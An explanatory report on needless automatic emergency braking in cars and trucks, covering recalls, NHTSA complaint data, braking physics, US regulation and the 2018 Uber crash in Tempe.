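The cause of false braking was unusually clear in a November 2026 recall by the truck maker Paccar. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* describes how radar software failed to save its settings and returned to a default value for the radar's mounting position. The truck could then treat a stationary or slow-moving object in the left lane as relevant and brake for it. Paccar recalled more than 6,000 trucks but estimated that only 0.1%, or about six, had the fault. It knew of eight reports and no injuries.

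In such a case, the object in the left lane may be real and only its estimated position wrong. A perfect anomaly detector would not prevent this error, because the fault arises when the software determines whether an object is in the vehicle's path.

### Why the same mistake can have different consequences

Whether needless braking leads to a collision from behind depends largely on how much speed the vehicle loses. Suppose the following driver starts at the same speed and copies the braking exactly after a reaction time. The gap between the vehicles then shrinks by

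gap lost = speed lost × reaction time

With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the speeds from the Tesla and Daimler inquiries give the following distances.

| Needless braking | Speed lost | Gap lost |
|---|---|---|
| Most false activations, according to Daimler | 5 mph | 3.4 metres |
| Typical Tesla complaint, lower end | 10 mph | 6.7 metres |
| Typical Tesla complaint, upper end | 20 mph | 13.4 metres |
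| Complete stop from 55 mph | 55 mph | 37 metres |

At 70 mph, a driver following only half a second behind has a gap of about 16 metres, which is just enough to avoid hitting a car that loses 20 mph. A complete stop from 55 mph would use up a gap of one and a half seconds, and a following driver who reacted later or braked less hard would need more room. The lack of identified collisions in the Tesla inquiry is therefore plausible, even with many events.

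If the Tesla reports had included crashes as often as Nissan's did, there would have been about 430 crashes. Vehicle mass cannot explain this difference, since both inquiries cover only passenger cars. The kind of braking is a more likely reason. All three AEB inquiries include reported crashes, while the one inquiry into cruise control and driver assistance has none. AEB has to brake hard to prevent a collision, so a false activation can slow the car more before the driver overrides it.

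Mass matters more once a collision happens. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* quotes the concern of a truckers' association that an 80,000-pound (36-tonne) truck could stop for no reason. If a two-tonne car hits such a truck from behind and the two move on together, momentum conservation gives the car's change in speed:

change in car's speed = difference in speed × 36 / (36 + 2)

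When a two-tonne car runs into a heavy truck, it loses about 95% of the difference in speed between them, compared with 50% when it hits another two-tonne car, so its occupants are more likely to be injured at the same closing speed. A truck can also crash without being hit. Land Line describes a false activation on a snowy Michigan highway that made a truck jackknife and almost run into the median.

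The way reports reached NHTSA probably also widens the contrast. Tesla's own records contained about 22 reports for every complaint made to the agency, while Daimler's contained about 11. Honda analysed 412 reports, roughly four for each of the 106 that NHTSA received. A private owner may report every alarming slowdown, while a haulage company may keep paperwork mainly when there is damage or an insurance claim. The 7% crash share for Daimler therefore probably overstates the risk that a false activation ends in a crash.

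### What complaint counts leave out

Converting these counts into a rate of false braking requires the distance driven with the systems active, which NHTSA did not publish. If each of the 695,000 Teslas covered 40,000 miles before the inquiry closed, with one of the investigated systems switched on for 30% of those miles, the exposure would be about 8.3 billion miles. The actual rate would then depend on how many events drivers reported.

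| Share of events reported | Miles between events | Hours between events at 60 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 322,000 | 5,400 |
| 10% | 32,000 | 540 |
| 1% | 3,200 | 54 |

The calculation from pixels to braking assumed a target of one needless braking per 1,000 hours. Under the assumptions here, the Teslas would meet that target only if drivers reported at least 19% of events. Drivers seem unlikely to have reported that large a share, since the slowdowns usually ended when they pressed the accelerator. But some reports may describe justified braking, which would make the true rate of needless braking lower.

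Comparisons between makers are even less reliable. Tesla has about 27 times as many reports per vehicle as Daimler, and the gap per mile would be wider still because a long-haul truck covers far more distance in a year than a private car. This doesn't show that the trucks' detection is better, because Tesla's cruise control adjusts speed throughout a journey and so has far more opportunities to brake wrongly than the trucks' AEB, which rarely acts.

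Publicity also affects the number of complaints. In the closing document, NHTSA gives 99 complaints about Tesla by the end of 2021 and 314 by 16 February 2022, less than seven weeks later. The agency notes that the complaints coincided with a recall, the opening of the inquiry and media coverage. News reports can encourage owners to report braking they would otherwise have ignored, and may lead some to blame a known fault for an ordinary slowdown. When attention fades, complaints can fall even if the cars behave as before. The decline to three complaints in the first half of 2026 is too large to dismiss, but it does not measure how much the software improved.

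A driver's account also gives little evidence of why the software braked. The software could brake on a clear road because it mistook a shadow for an object, placed a vehicle in the wrong lane, or used the wrong speed limit. Only the first error resembles a false positive from a road anomaly detector. Even when a driver mentions a shadow in a complaint, the software may have reacted to something else, because the driver is inferring the cause afterward.

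NHTSA asked Daimler for stored braking data related to each report, including speed, duration and maximum deceleration. Investigators could use these logs to identify which system braked and how hard. They could not calculate a rate of false activations from them, because logs collected after complaints omit false activations that nobody reported. Investigators would need records of every activation and every mile driven by a group of vehicles, with video or other sensor data to judge whether each activation was justified.

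Driverless cars also stop abruptly for no reason, according to a study by George Mason University professor Missy Cummings cited in Land Line. The Tesla drivers typically pressed the accelerator when their cars braked needlessly, but a driverless car has nobody to do this.

### What regulators require and test

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, the US rule on AEB for cars and light trucks, covers false activation as well as failure to brake. NHTSA issued it in May 2024 as *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* summarises its main requirements, which concern real hazards. A vehicle must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h). It must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for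 pedestrians. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

Avoiding a collision at higher speed requires an earlier decision. For a stationary vehicle ahead, the latest moment to begin braking is

time before impact = v / (2a)

where v is the speed and a the deceleration. At 8 m/s², a car has to start braking 0.8 seconds before impact at 30 mph and 1.7 seconds before impact at 62 mph. The system therefore has to commit while the object is farther away and the driver still has time to steer around it. More of its decisions could turn out to be needless, unless its sensors and predictions improve as well.

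The car makers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, has made a similar objection. It challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* reports that the case was still pending in November 2026. The association's head, John Bozzella, argues that without substantial changes the rule would make cars behave unpredictably and erratically. Car makers have an interest in a weaker rule, but the risk he describes follows from the need to brake earlier.

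On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for major car makers to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, preliminary tests of model year 2025 vehicles found difficulties at high speed and in low light. The agency asks the public for data on false-positive braking and the safety risks of unexpected braking. The 2029 deadline remains in place until NHTSA adopts a final rule.

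Heavy trucks have no equivalent US requirement. NHTSA and FMCSA, the federal agency for commercial trucking, proposed one in *Heavy Vehicle Automatic Emergency Braking; AEB Test Devices* (2023) but had not made it final by November 2026. Land Line reports that truckers commenting on the proposal described false activations caused by overpass shadows and by guardrails on curves. These are anecdotes, mostly from opponents of the rule, though the reports about shadows resemble the Tesla complaints.

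Many countries outside the United States apply UN Regulation 152 to automatic emergency braking in cars and vans. The regulation requires manufacturers to design their systems to avoid emergency braking when no collision is imminent.

A track test with a known trigger, such as the steel plate in NHTSA's test of the Freightliner, can reveal a repeatable fault but not how often a vehicle brakes needlessly in ordinary traffic. Even after 100 test runs without false braking, the failure rate in that one situation could be up to about 3%, by the statistical rule used earlier for false components. The runs would also leave out any shadow, road marking or bend that the test designers had not thought of.

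### One second of suppressed braking in Tempe

Measures against false alarms can delay the response to a real hazard. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object at different times, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, which made it harder to predict that she would cross the car's path.

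The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in such cases, because a false alarm could otherwise cause a needless and extreme manoeuvre. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard while the human operator had a chance to take over. The car sounded an alert and began to slow 0.2 seconds before it hit the woman at 39 mph.

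The car covered most of the remaining distance during the second in which braking was suppressed. At 43 mph, roughly its speed when the delay began, a car travels 23 metres in 1.2 seconds, about the distance it needs to stop at 8 m/s². After the delay, only about 4 metres were left. Immediate full braking would probably not have prevented the collision, since brakes take time to build up force, but it could have made the impact much slower. Uber's software also limited how hard and how abruptly the car would brake, so removing the delay alone would have achieved less.

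The investigators identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, not the software's delay. But Uber had relied on that operator to respond during the second in which its software did nothing, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted AEB while its own system was in control. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay.
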